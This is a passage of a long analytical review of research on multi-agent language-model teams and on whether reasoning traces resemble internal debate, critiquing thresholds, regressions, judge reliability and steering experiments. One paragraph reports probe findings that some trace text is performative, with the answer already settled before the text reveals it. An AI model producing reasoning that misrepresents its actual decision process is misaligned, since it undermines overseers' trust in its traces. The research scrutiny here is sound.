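The study's most quoted figures are probably those for error amplification, 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for a centralised team. Kim and colleagues estimated them from the tokens in the agents' logs to measure the extra work that coordination failures cause, so they don't mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often. By the success rates above, independent agents failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. The independent agents also didn't vote on an answer, so their poor results aren't evidence against self-consistency, which the study didn't test.

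### Where the 45% threshold comes from

To find out what predicts success, Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to all 260 configurations. The part of it that concerns the number of agents is

$$\text{score} = \dots + 0.040\,A + 0.250\,B - 0.236\,AB + \dots$$

Here $A$ is the logarithm of one plus the number of agents, and $B$ is the single-agent baseline, both measured in standard deviations from their average. Raising $A$ by one unit changes the predicted score by $0.040 - 0.236B$. This change is positive for low baselines and falls to zero at $B = 0.040/0.236 \approx 0.17$, which Kim and colleagues convert to a baseline of about 45%. Above that level, the formula predicts that adding agents lowers the score, an effect called capability saturation.

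The 45% threshold is approximate. It corresponds to a point 0.17 standard deviations above average, which should lie somewhat above the average success rate of 46.6%. The coefficient of 0.040 is also too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and a different value would change the threshold. The calculation holds everything else constant, but in practice, adding agents also adds messages and turns.

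Whether a threshold exists depends on the coefficient of −0.236. Its p-value is 0.004, so an effect this large would appear by chance in about 4 of 1,000 such studies if the true value were zero. That calculation treats the 260 configurations as independent, although they come from only six benchmarks. The p-value rose to 0.105 when Kim and colleagues allowed for this, and to 0.084 when they instead corrected for having tested 19 coefficients. Both values are above the usual significance cutoff of 0.05.

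They nevertheless describe capability saturation as the finding that survives both corrections. The coefficient that survives is the 0.250 for the baseline by itself, whose corrected p-value is also 0.004. It means that systems score higher on tasks where their model already does well alone, which is unsurprising and doesn't show whether added agents help.

The whole formula explains a modest part of the variation in scores, with an R squared of 0.373 on held-out data. A formula using only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the baseline and all the coordination measures together add very little. In January 2026, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) reported 0.513 for an earlier version with four benchmarks. Adding two more benchmarks lowered that figure considerably.

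A count by Kim and colleagues gives better support for the threshold. For each of eight models on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, they checked whether the best of the four designs beat the single agent when the single agent scored below 45% and lost when it scored above. The rule was right in 15 of 16 cases. But each score rests on 20 tasks, so a single task can turn a tie into a gain, and the best of four noisy scores will often beat one noisy score by luck. Using the average of the four designs, the rule is right in 13 of 16 cases, and the three misses are all weak models for which the rule predicted a gain.

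The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026). Its abstract describes the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". That seems right, though even the practical rule has exceptions, since Kim and colleagues recommend a decentralised team for office tasks with a baseline of 63%. Kim and Liu had earlier been more optimistic about teams than the paper's title suggests, writing that smarter models "don't replace the need for multi-agent systems, they accelerate it", provided the design suits the task.

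### How discussion can lower a good score

The earlier formula for repair and damage rates is enough to produce a threshold of this kind. With a repair rate of $a$ and a damage rate of $b$, a round of discussion leaves accuracy unchanged at

$$p = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

and lowers it above that point, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calls the conformity-to-truth threshold. Take $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.1$, so that discussion corrects a wrong agent twice as readily as it misleads a right one. The break-even point is $0.2/0.3$, or 67%. An agent that is right 60% of the time gains $0.4 \times 0.2 - 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.02$, or 2 points. An agent at 80% loses 4 points, because $0.2 \times 0.2 - 0.8 \times 0.1 = -0.04$.

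More rounds move both agents towards 67%. Each round closes 30% of the remaining gap, so the agent at 80% falls to 76% and then about 73%, while the agent at 60% rises to 62% and then about 63%.

A break-even point of 45% would require $b$ to be larger than $a$, so discussion would have to mislead right agents more readily than it corrected wrong ones. This could happen when messages take up space that an agent needs for its own work, but there is no reason to expect the same ratio on every task. The formula also assumes that $a$ and $b$ don't depend on how many of the other agents are right. In a team of strong models, a right agent will see fewer wrong answers, so $b$ is probably smaller and the break-even point higher.

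The results from Gao and colleagues give an idea of how high it can be. On 500 competition maths problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 458 alone. The debate solved 16 of the 42 that it missed and failed on only 3 of the 458. Those rates put the break-even point at about 98%, and accuracy rose from 91.6% to 94.2%, even though the baseline was twice the supposed threshold. (Some of the switches are chance, since the debate and the single agent ran separately.)

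### A test with simulated customers

The benchmarks behind the 45% rule don't include a user. Yang and Shi (2026) tested the rule on customer service in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* They used τ²-bench, in which an agent for an airline, a shop or a telecoms company must follow a written policy while talking to a customer. Another model plays the customer, who gives out information bit by bit and, in the telecoms tasks, also operates the faulty phone.

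Yang and Shi compared one agent with a centralised team made from the same model. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a database agent looked things up and made changes, and an adviser interpreted the policy. They first ran the single agent without a limit, then let the team write up to four times the single agent's 75th-percentile token count per conversation. They preregistered the plan and ran about 7,950 conversations.

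Across the 13 pairings of model and customer type that passed the technical checks, the team did worse than the single agent in 12 and tied in one. In the main analysis, the team scored an average of 28 points lower. With a fixed simulated customer, the single agent was the better choice at every capability level measured, because even where the two tied, the team used almost three times as many tokens.

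The rule predicted the direction correctly in 10 of the 12 pairings that were clearly above or below 45%. That count makes the rule look better than it is, because all 10 were above the threshold, where it always predicts that the single agent wins. It predicted a gain from the team in the two pairings below the threshold, both in telecoms, but the teams lost 13 and 22 points. Without any token limit, the first team still lost 10 points, and the second matched the single agent but used 5.5 times as many tokens.

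Part of the loss came from this particular team's design. The orchestrator couldn't see the descriptions of the database agent's tools, so it ordered changes using tools that didn't exist or the wrong inputs. The database agent carried out only 25% of these orders exactly as written, against a registered target of 90%. A fix raised that to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the main experiment with it. About three quarters of the average loss came from conversations in which the team ran out of tokens before finishing.

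They also gave a single agent the team's cycle of planning and reviewing, in one context and under the same token limit. These are the success rates in per cent for the three pairings with the lowest baselines:

| | One agent | One agent that plans and reviews | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms, GPT-5 nano | 32.7 | 27.3 | 19.3 |
| Telecoms, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 34.0 | 36.0 | 12.0 |
| Airline, GPT-5 nano | 42.7 | 45.3 | 45.3 |

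The planning agent did about as well as the ordinary agent and, in telecoms, clearly better than the team. So planning didn't cause the team's weaker results. They came from splitting the work between agents or from hiding the tool descriptions from the agent that planned, and the experiment can't separate the two.

One result supports the 45% rule. When Yang and Shi used a different model as the airline customer, GPT-5 nano scored 37.3% alone and the team scored 10 points higher. The rule predicts a gain when the single agent scores below 45%, but this was the only such gain among many comparisons. A rule that depends on which model plays the customer would also be hard to apply to real customers.

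### Weak agents or different tasks

Even a clear downward slope, with gains for weak agents and losses for strong ones, could be partly an artefact. Strong agents have little room to improve and weak ones have little room to decline, so the slope would appear even if team scores were unrelated to single-agent scores.

A related problem is that the gain is the team's score minus the baseline. If a single agent is unlucky on a small test, its baseline comes out too low and its gain too high. Yang and Shi work out the size of the distortion. If the true gain changes by $\beta$ for each point of true capability, a plot of measured gains against measured baselines will tend to have the slope

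$$\lambda\beta - (1-\lambda),$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of the variation in measured baselines that reflects real differences. Suppose that true baselines have a standard deviation of 20 points and that each test has 20 tasks, which gives a sampling error of about 11 points. Then $\lambda$ is about 0.76, and the slope will be about −0.24 even if capability makes no difference to the gain. The same effect may contribute to Kim's coefficient of −0.236, because 52 of the 260 configurations are the single-agent runs from which the baselines come.

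To avoid this, Yang and Shi measured each model's capability by its scores with the other two types of customer. The slope was then −0.41, with a 95% interval from −1.51 to +0.68, which is compatible with either a steep decline or none.

The most damaging objection seems to be that a low baseline may reflect the task rather than the model. In the two telecoms pairings, for example, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 34%, but it averaged 78% with the other customers, so it was hardly a weak model. In Kim's data, single agents scored about the same on financial analysis (34.9%) and Terminal-Bench (34.4%), yet a centralised team gained 28 points on financial analysis and lost almost 7 on Terminal-Bench. The obvious difference is that financial analysis divides into parts, and a developer learns more from knowing that about a task than from its baseline.

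### Saturation without deliberation

Capability saturation, to the extent that it holds, shows that added agents help less as single agents get stronger, but not that internal deliberation is the cause. The models in these studies differ in knowledge, tool use and many other ways besides how long they reason, and neither Gao's group nor Kim's turned off thinking in a model while keeping everything else the same. Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to coordination overhead, which would exist regardless of how the models reasoned internally.

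Gao's results are direct evidence that the gain from added agents can shrink without long reasoning traces, since the large falls on programming and school maths came with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The worked example that removed debate's advantage in 2024 had a similar effect on a GPT-3.5 model.

Reasoning models can still gain from working in a team. Kim and colleagues tested three newer ones on web research, all with the same score on an index of general capability. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 45% of tasks alone and 48% with its best team. Gemini 3 Pro went from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. Choosing the best of four team designs inflates these gains, and each score is based on only 100 tasks. But a gain of 14 points would be hard to explain if a model's internal deliberation already did everything a team could do.

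## January 2026: reasoning traces are found to resemble discussions

The studies of 2025 compared final scores, which can't reveal whether a trace contains anything like a discussion. If internal deliberation has replaced debate, reasoning models should at least write more of it than ordinary models do. In January 2026, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, which also appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. (This is Junsol Kim, not the Yubin Kim of the 45% rule.)

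### Six models and a judge

Kim and colleagues gave six models the same 8,262 problems from public benchmarks of logic, competition maths, graduate-level science, general knowledge and instruction-following. Two were reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Two were instruction-tuned models built from the same base models, DeepSeek-V3 (R1's counterpart) and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct (QwQ's counterpart). The other two were Llama models. Instruction-tuned models don't write a separate trace by default, so the researchers prompted them to put step-by-step reasoning between tags and treated that text as their trace.

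A seventh model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read each trace and counted instances of the four conversational behaviours described earlier: question and answer, perspective shift, conflict of perspectives, and reconciliation.

The judge also counted instances of 12 socio-emotional roles, which Robert Bales devised in 1950 to classify what people say in small groups. The roles fall into four categories: asking for information, opinions or suggestions; giving them; positive reactions such as agreement; and negative reactions such as disagreement, antagonism and tension. Tension includes expressing uncertainty, so not every negative reaction is an objection.

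### How the judge read a chemistry problem

In one published example, a ring-shaped molecule goes through four reactions, and the task is to count the chemically distinct hydrogen atoms in the product. The judge divided R1's trace among five perspectives: a planner, an expert who recalls similar reactions, a builder who pictures the molecules, a sceptical verifier, and a pragmatist who considers the multiple-choice options. It then labelled the trace passage by passage.

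Some of the judge's labels are easy to accept. It labels a passage that begins "Yes, that makes sense" as agreement and reconciliation, and it marks a disagreement when the verifier tries a name for a compound and answers itself "No". Other labels are doubtful. The planner writes that two reactions will probably occur because the recipe calls for two equivalents of one ingredient. The verifier repeats this point with "But with two equivalents, likely two additions". The judge labels this a perspective shift and a conflict, perhaps because the sentence starts with "But".

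DeepSeek-V3 answered the same question in a numbered list. The judge found one perspective, no shifts and no conflicts. V3 left most of the structures vague and gave the wrong answer, 8, which it called "a reasonable estimate".

In a second example, R1 has to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire." R1 proposes "deep-seated hatred", then objects that "deep-seated" wasn't in the original, and the judge reasonably marks a disagreement. But the judge also marks antagonism, which is supposed to mean lowering someone else's status, when R1 proposes "I hurled my hatred into the fiery blaze", even though the word "hatred" comes from the original sentence.

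The paper's main statistics come from a single count over each whole trace, which seems to be much stricter than judging each passage separately. The judge marked more than 30 conflicts in the published part of the chemistry trace when it went passage by passage, whereas whole traces on graduate-level science questions averaged about six conflicts by the single count.

### Differences between the models

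Longer traces have more room for every behaviour, and some problems invite more of it than others. Kim and colleagues therefore fitted

$$Y_{ij} = \alpha + \beta_{m(j)} + \gamma \log(\text{length}_{ij}) + \mu_i + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $Y_{ij}$ is 1 if trace $j$ on problem $i$ shows the behaviour more than once and 0 otherwise. The term $\mu_i$ absorbs everything specific to the problem, and $\beta_{m(j)}$ is the difference between the model that wrote the trace and its instruction-tuned counterpart. A coefficient of 0.345 means that the behaviour appears more than once in an extra 34.5% of traces, after the adjustment for length. These are the differences in percentage points:

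| | R1 minus DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ minus Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Perspective shift | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives | +1.2 | +29.3 |
| Reconciliation | +19.1 | +34.4 |
| Asking | +18.9 | +20.0 |
| Giving | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Positive reactions | +27.8 | +31.2 |
| Negative reactions | +16.2 | +45.0 |

Reasoning models also more often combined asking with giving, and positive with negative reactions, in one trace. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign of two-sided conversation. (For R1, the published result for combining positive and negative reactions is identical to the one for asking, down to the confidence interval, so one of them may be a copying error.)

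The most important result for debate is probably the one on conflict, the behaviour closest to one agent telling another that it is wrong. At equal length, R1 showed 1.2 points more conflict than DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reliable increase (the 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 2.7 points). The main text lists R1's other three increases and leaves this result to a supplementary table. R1 did question itself and change approach more than DeepSeek-V3. In the Qwen pair, the reasoning model showed increases in all three behaviours.

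The adjustment for length may also be too weak. Suppose a model poses and answers questions at random, on average once every 500 words. A trace of 200 words then has about a 6% chance of containing more than one such exchange, a trace of 2,000 words has a 91% chance, and a trace of 20,000 words is practically certain to. Each step multiplies the length by ten, so the formula assigns the same increase to both, but the first adds 85 percentage points and the second only 9. A straight line can't fit that pattern, so some of the effect of length may be counted as a difference between models.

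In another respect, the adjustment may be too strict. If R1's output contains objections to its own steps at the same rate as V3's but is ten times as long, it contains ten times as many objections. Someone deciding whether a debate is still worth paying for would care about the total as well as the rate.

### Counting perspectives and giving them personalities

Kim and colleagues also had the judge count the distinct perspectives in each trace. In their chart, reasoning models average roughly three and the instruction-tuned models between one and two. The count depends heavily on the judge's instructions, which list as signs of a perspective words such as "but", "wait" and "actually", movement between subproblems, and shifts from setting up a problem to calculating or checking. A student's work that sets up an equation, solves it and checks the result could count as three perspectives under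 these instructions.

For each perspective, the judge filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire and wrote a short description of its expertise. The questionnaire gives scores from 1 to 5 on the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. The diversity of a trace on one trait is the standard deviation of that trait across its perspectives. In the chemistry example, the five neuroticism scores are 2, 1, 5, 2 and 1, with the 5 going to the builder, who struggles to picture the molecules. Their mean is 2.2, and the diversity is

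$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2^2 + 1.2^2 + 2.8^2 + 0.2^2 + 1.2^2}{5}} \approx 1.47.$$

V3's trace has one perspective, so its diversity is zero on every trait.

With the number of perspectives held constant, both reasoning models showed more diversity than their counterparts on four of the traits, with the largest gaps in neuroticism (0.57 for R1 and 0.83 for QwQ) and agreeableness (0.30 and 0.49). Diversity in conscientiousness was lower, by 0.29 and 0.40, because nearly all the perspectives came across as diligent. Kim and colleagues point to a similar pattern in research on human teams, where variety in extraversion and neuroticism helps a team and variety in conscientiousness hurts it. The descriptions of expertise were also more spread out in the reasoning models' traces.

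As a check that didn't depend on the judge's reading of whole traces, they fed traces from four of the models into Llama 3.1-8B and recorded which of its internal features activated. R1's traces activated a wider range of features related to personality and expertise. This is evidence about R1's text, because the features belong to a different model reading it. Longer text would also tend to activate more features.

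### More of it on harder problems

R1's traces contained more of these behaviours when the problem was harder. Kim and colleagues measured difficulty in two ways, with a rating from 1 to 7 by the judge model and with the number of instruction-tuned models, out of four, that got the problem wrong. Both gave the same general pattern. These are average counts per trace for five of the task types:

| Task | Difficulty (1–7) | Questions answered | Shifts | Conflicts | Reconciliations |
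|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 5.50 | 6.2 | 6.9 | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| Competition algebra | 4.80 | 8.1 | 6.2 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Logical fallacies | 4.15 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| True/false expressions | 1.17 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Logical deduction | 1.08 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 1.5 |

The pattern has exceptions. Logical deduction has the lowest difficulty rating, yet its traces contain more conflicts than those on logical fallacies. The table also doesn't adjust for length, and a model normally writes more on a hard problem, so higher counts may reflect longer traces rather than more argumentative ones.

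Even so, one would expect this pattern if the behaviours helped R1 solve problems, whereas a stylistic habit picked up in training could appear just as often on easy problems. The pattern also means that a benchmark of easy questions, where R1 deliberates little, would be a poor test of whether internal deliberation replaces debate.

### How reliable the judge is

To check the judge, Kim and colleagues compared its counts with those of a human rater and of GPT-5.2. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two raters' counts match perfectly and near 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.756 with the human and 0.875 with GPT-5.2 across the four behaviours and the four categories of roles. The judge may agree more closely with GPT-5.2 partly because both are language models and interpret text in similar ways.

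The judge agreed with the human rater most on conflict (0.864) and least on question and answer (0.634). So for R1, the largest difference between models is in question and answer, which the judge counts least reliably, and there is almost no difference in conflict, which it counts most reliably. The sample was also small. The paper describes one human rater and 80 traces, 50 of which came from a small model partway through training on a number puzzle.

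To test how well the judge identified perspectives, they used transcripts of 1,196 public debates among two to eight people. They removed the speakers' names, merged each transcript into one block of text and asked the judge to recover the speakers. Its estimates of the number of speakers had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the actual numbers. It assigned 82% of the words to the right person in debates with two speakers, 76% with three and 69% with four. The spread of expertise it inferred had a correlation of 0.55 with the spread in the speakers' real biographies.

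This is good evidence that the judge can separate voices when a text has several. But every transcript had at least two speakers, so the test couldn't show how often the judge finds several voices in one person's writing when that person hesitates and changes course. Transcripts of one person solving a problem aloud would have been a better control, because a reasoning trace might be the same kind of text.

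Kim and colleagues report no comparable check of the personality scores, and it's hard to think of one, since nobody knows the true personality of a passage in a reasoning trace. Part of the result also comes from the wording of the questionnaire. One item is that the speaker "tends to find fault with others", and agreement lowers the score for agreeableness. A passage that checks earlier work for errors is therefore likely to score as disagreeable, and the chemistry verifier got the lowest possible score. A trace that mixes calculating with checking will look diverse in personality even if it only switches between two ordinary steps of problem-solving.

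### Style, voices and minds

The judge had only the text, and a model could write "Wait" without reconsidering anything. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for such empty reasoning in DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They trained probes (small classifiers) to predict the model's final answer from its activations, the numbers it computes as it writes. On easy questions, the probes could often predict the answer long before the text revealed it, so some of the trace was for show. But backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probes detected a large change in the answer they predicted. At least this part of the discussion-like text seems to accompany real changes in the model's reasoning.

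The evidence that distinct voices lie behind the text is weaker. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort the paragraphs of traces into eight roles, including planner, explorer and verifier. Paragraphs that explored alternatives were common in three reasoning models and almost absent from an instruction-tuned one, which fits Kim and colleagues' findings on perspective shifts.

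Herrmann and colleagues then looked for the same roles in the activations. For each role they computed a direction, the average difference between activations when a prompt encouraged the role and when it discouraged it. For each paragraph, they ranked the eight roles by how far the activations pointed in each direction. The score was one divided by the rank of the role that the text suggested. Random ranking scores 0.34 on average. The activations scored between 0.35 and 0.54, and they beat a fixed list of roles, ordered from most to least common, in only two of the four models. The explorer direction was also active in the instruction-tuned model, whose text hardly explored. The directions overlap heavily, so they may be crude, but so far the roles are much clearer in the text than in the activations.

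Kim and colleagues write that their goal is "not to take sides" on whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating a discussion, and they don't claim to have found separate minds. But they also use stronger language, writing that the model "appears to reason by simulating internal societies". In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) had already objected to much milder language. They argue that even "reasoning trace" and "thinking" wrongly suggest human-like steps that a reader can take at face value, and that these words have led to questionable research. The objection applies most strongly to the personality scores, and less to counts of how often a text corrects itself, which don't depend on any view about who is doing the correcting.

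### No debate in the experiment

Kim and colleagues' observational comparisons are between models working alone. They never added debate, critique or any other external structure to a reasoning model. The paper does include conversations among several personas, but a single model wrote them as training examples for smaller models. The work therefore belongs entirely in the one-agent column of the four-cell test, and it does not measure what a second agent would have added to R1 or QwQ.

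The paper's statistical model attributes more than 20% of the reasoning models' accuracy advantage to the behaviours. The abstract on Google's publication page, which seems to describe another version of the analysis, gives a figure of over 60%. Kim and colleagues also ran steering and training experiments to test whether the behaviours cause better answers. But even if internal deliberation accounted for all of a trace's accuracy, the trace could still contain errors that a separate agent would catch.

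## Whether the discussion inside the trace causes better answers

Reasoning models write more discussion-like text than ordinary models and answer more questions correctly, but the discussion may not be the cause of the better answers. Counts of discussion features can also be misleading. In a supplementary table from Kim and colleagues, which covers 8,262 problems, each extra question and answer in a trace was associated with 0.9 percentage points higher accuracy, and each extra positive reaction with 2.0 points higher accuracy. Each extra conflict or change of perspective was associated with 0.6 points lower accuracy.

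Conflict in a trace probably goes with wrong answers because hard problems lead to more of both. This analysis adjusted for the length of a trace but not for the problem, so these figures don't establish that models should argue with themselves less. The figures for positive reactions may overstate their benefit, because a model has more reason to write "Yes, that works" once it has found the right answer.

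Kim and colleagues got around this by changing the behaviour and checking what happened to the answers. They altered a model's activations while it was writing, and also trained small models on different styles of reasoning.

### Steering with one feature

The steering experiment used DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a small Llama model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's output. At each layer, this model represents a token as a list of 4,096 numbers, its activations. Single numbers in the list are hard to interpret because each one usually helps to represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the whole list from a few patterns in a large stock:

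$$h \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{32768} f_i\, d_i.$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $d_i$ is a pattern, $f_i$ is its strength, and $b$ is a constant. "Sparse" means nearly all the strengths are zero for any one token. The patterns, called features, often correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a tone. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages in which it is active.

Kim and colleagues took features from an autoencoder for layer 15, collected about 50 passages for each, and had a language model judge how many were conversational. From the features that scored highly, they picked number 30939, which is active on words like "Oh!" and which Gemini 2.5 Pro summarised as a marker of surprise, realisation or acknowledgment. About 66% of its passages were conversational, a higher share than for 99% of features.

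Steering means adding a feature to the activations at every token while the model writes:

$$h' = h + s\, d_{30939}.$$

A positive $s$ pushes the model towards text in which the feature is active, and a negative $s$ pushes it away. The test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, using each number at most once. The numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, make 32 as $(30-25+3)\times 4$. The table gives accuracy on 1,024 puzzles and the change in several behaviours per trace, compared with no steering:

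| | $s=-10$ | $s=0$ | $s=+10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 27.1% | 54.8% |
| Questions answered | −0.8 | – | +2.2 |
| Perspective shifts | −1.0 | – | +1.2 |
| Conflicts | −1.3 | – | +1.1 |
| Reconciliations | −0.1 | – | +0.4 |
| Checks against the target | −2.3 | – | +5.8 |
| Backtracking | −1.1 | – | +0.9 |

Strengthening the feature doubled accuracy, while weakening it lowered accuracy only about three points, from 27.1% to 23.8%. Chance could explain that drop if the two results are treated as separate samples of 1,024 puzzles, though a puzzle-by-puzzle comparison might be more sensitive. The experiment is therefore good evidence that adding something to this model's traces helped, but weak evidence that the discussion already in them contributed much to its accuracy.

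Steering with any feature might change a model's accuracy just by disturbing its activations, so Kim and colleagues also steered with 300 random conversational features and 300 random non-conversational ones, on 16 puzzles each. Accuracy averaged 4.2 points higher with the conversational features, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 6.8. It was much higher with feature 30939 than with either group.

Most of its 28-point gain must then come from something particular to that feature, since being conversational seems to add about four points. The source of even those four points is unclear, because the conversational group included only features that tend to be active near the start of a sentence, while the other group had no such restriction. A feature that acts at the start of a sentence may affect what the model does next whether or not it is related to conversation.

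### Discussion, checking or more attempts

In one published example, the model had to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without steering, it wrote a single paragraph that divided by 2.5 and multiplied by 1.5, although neither number was available, and gave a wrong answer. With steering, it wrote a much longer trace, the middle of which the paper omits, and tried one combination after another until it reached 46 + 54 + 52 − 77 = 75.

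The word "Wait" appears throughout the steered trace, usually before another combination or a check. No passage defends an answer against an objection. The trace looks much more like a search than a debate, and a longer search might be enough to explain the higher accuracy. Suppose that each attempt succeeds 27.1% of the time and that the model always recognises a correct sum when it finds one. Two independent attempts would then succeed with probability

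$$1-(1-0.271)^2 \approx 0.47,$$

and three with probability 0.61. The steered model's 54.8% lies between the two. This calculation treats all puzzles as equally hard, which makes extra attempts look more useful than they are, but it shows that the gain isn't too large for simple persistence to produce.

Kim and colleagues adjusted for length when they counted conversational behaviours but report no such adjustment for accuracy. A fairer comparison would let the unsteered model keep trying until it had written as much as the steered one. If the printed example is typical, steering may mainly have returned the model to the long, exploratory style it learned from R1.

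They tried to separate some of the ways steering could affect accuracy. Their analysis gives an indirect effect of 0.066 through four problem-solving behaviours: checking a result, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. The remaining direct effect is 0.228, so the four behaviours account for about 22% of the total.

Kim and colleagues take the direct effect to mean that conversational features help the model explore possible solutions. But "direct" means only that the effect doesn't pass through the four behaviours they counted, so it would include the benefit of simply writing more. The analysis also doesn't include questions, conflicts or changes of perspective as steps between steering and accuracy, so it can't attribute any of the gain to them.

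On Countdown, it may not be possible to count discussion and checking separately. One trace from the training experiments begins with four sums that miss a target of 14, each followed by a remark such as "This does not equal 14." In that passage the judge model counted four checks, but also four questions with answers, four changes of perspective and four conflicts. Counted this way, a model that only tests sums and rejects them will score high on discussion.

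At equal length, the steered traces also activated about 316 more features related to personality and 391 more related to expertise, as classified by a language model. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that steering brings in a wider range of perspectives.

Some features have conflicting labels, though. The paper lists feature 26139 both as a personality feature, labelled "phrases related to social interaction and community engagement", and as an expertise feature, labelled "mathematical concepts related to integers and their properties". In a trace full of whole numbers, the mathematical label seems much more likely to be right. Feature 14476 also has two labels, one about emotional themes in stories and one about quantities and units. The apparent increase in personality features may therefore be partly due to more arithmetic in the trace.

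### Training on dialogue and on monologue

In the training experiments, Kim and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-2.5-3B, a small base model without instruction tuning, on Countdown for 250 steps. Correct answers earned 90% of the reward and correct formatting earned 10%. Accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%. Questions and conflicts became more common throughout training, although neither was directly rewarded. Changes of perspective increased until about step 160 and then declined, and reconciliation hardly increased.

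At step 40, a sample trace was a numbered list of possible sums. By step 120, the model was writing "we" and adding comments such as "Again, no luck" between attempts. The judge divided this text between two perspectives, one that calculates and one that assesses progress. So a reward for correct answers can produce discussion-like text without any examples of it. This doesn't show that the discussion raised accuracy, because checking increased more than any other behaviour over the same period, and a failed sum can count as both checking and discussion.

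A comparison of two training styles comes closer to a causal test. A larger Qwen model wrote dialogues among two, three or four characters, and Kim and colleagues kept 600 that reached the correct answer. The same model also wrote ordinary step-by-step solutions to the same problems, in one voice. One copy of the small model learned to reproduce the dialogues and another the monologues, and both then went through the same reinforcement learning. The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B. Accuracy on Countdown was as follows:

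| Model | Training step | Dialogue first | Monologue first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 40 | about 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 40% | about 18% |

By the end of training, the dialogue and monologue versions of Qwen had nearly converged in accuracy, but those of Llama had not. The paper is inconsistent about this. Its main text reports higher final accuracy with dialogue, but the caption of its learning curves reports that both styles eventually converge. Dialogue mostly helped Qwen learn faster. It may have raised the accuracy that Llama could reach, or the monologue version of Llama may have needed more than 250 steps to catch up.

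Kim and colleagues conclude that the conversational structure itself causes the improvement, since both training sets contain the same problems and the same correct answers. But the reasoning between problem and answer differs. One printed example asks for the smallest sum of two numbers whose greatest common divisor is 8 and whose least common multiple is 112. In the dialogue, one character rejects the pair 2 and 7, claiming that they share a factor, then concedes when another character objects that they don't. The monologue keeps both possible pairs from the start and reaches 72 without a mistake.

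The dialogue therefore shows how to notice an error and recover from it, while the monologue has no errors to correct. The instructions for writing the dialogues encouraged this by mentioning that disagreement can help the reasoning, while those for the monologues asked only for step-by-step work. A small model that gets nearly every puzzle wrong at first could learn a lot from examples of recovery, however many voices they contain. A third training set, in which a single voice makes the same mistakes and corrects them, would show whether the number of voices matters.

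In a related experiment with larger models, Wang and Peng (2026), in *Aha-Flow Distillation*, had a language model rewrite reasoning traces so that "Wait, actually the formula is ..." became "I'm correcting myself: the formula is ...". The rewriting kept every dead end, correction and check, and changed only the phrases that introduced them. They then trained Qwen3-8B on its own output, guided by a copy of the model that was given a reference for each problem.

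The trained model averaged 59.2% on two mathematics competitions with the original traces as references, and 59.5% when half of the problems had rewritten traces instead. Removing much of the conversational wording apparently didn't lower scores as long as the corrections stayed. The evidence is weak, because Wang and Peng did not test rewritten traces alone and Qwen3-8B could already reason at length before this training. Short solutions worked better as references than either set of traces, at 60.8%. Wang and Peng also cite earlier findings that the most important steps in a trace are mostly not self-corrections, and that weaker models can change strategy so often that they abandon good lines of reasoning.

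Kim and colleagues tested whether the benefit of dialogue carries over to another task. They took small models that had learned from dialogues about Countdown, a number puzzle, and trained them to judge 23,299 political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact as true, half true or false. These models improved faster at the start than models that hadn't learned from the dialogues. The experiment didn't include models that had learned from monologues, so any worked reasoning from a stronger model might have produced the same early improvement.

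Nearly all of the causal evidence comes from Countdown, an unusual task. A model can test a proposed calculation immediately and know for certain whether it fails, so trying and rejecting many ideas works well. A model that makes a wrong assumption about a chemical reaction gets no such signal. The models were also small, with 3 or 8 billion parameters against R1's 671 billion, and the training runs limited each response to 1,024 tokens, far less than a reasoning model often writes. The results make it plausible that self-questioning helps R1 on hard science problems, but nobody has shown this with experiments of this kind.

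### Discussion after the answer is settled

Even real checking may come too late to affect an answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point at which a model settles on what it will answer. They took a finished trace, cut it off after the first sentence and made the model answer immediately. They repeated this after the second sentence, and so on to the end. If $p_i$ is the model's confidence in its answer after $i$ sentences, the commitment boundary is the sentence that brings the largest jump:

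$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1}).$$

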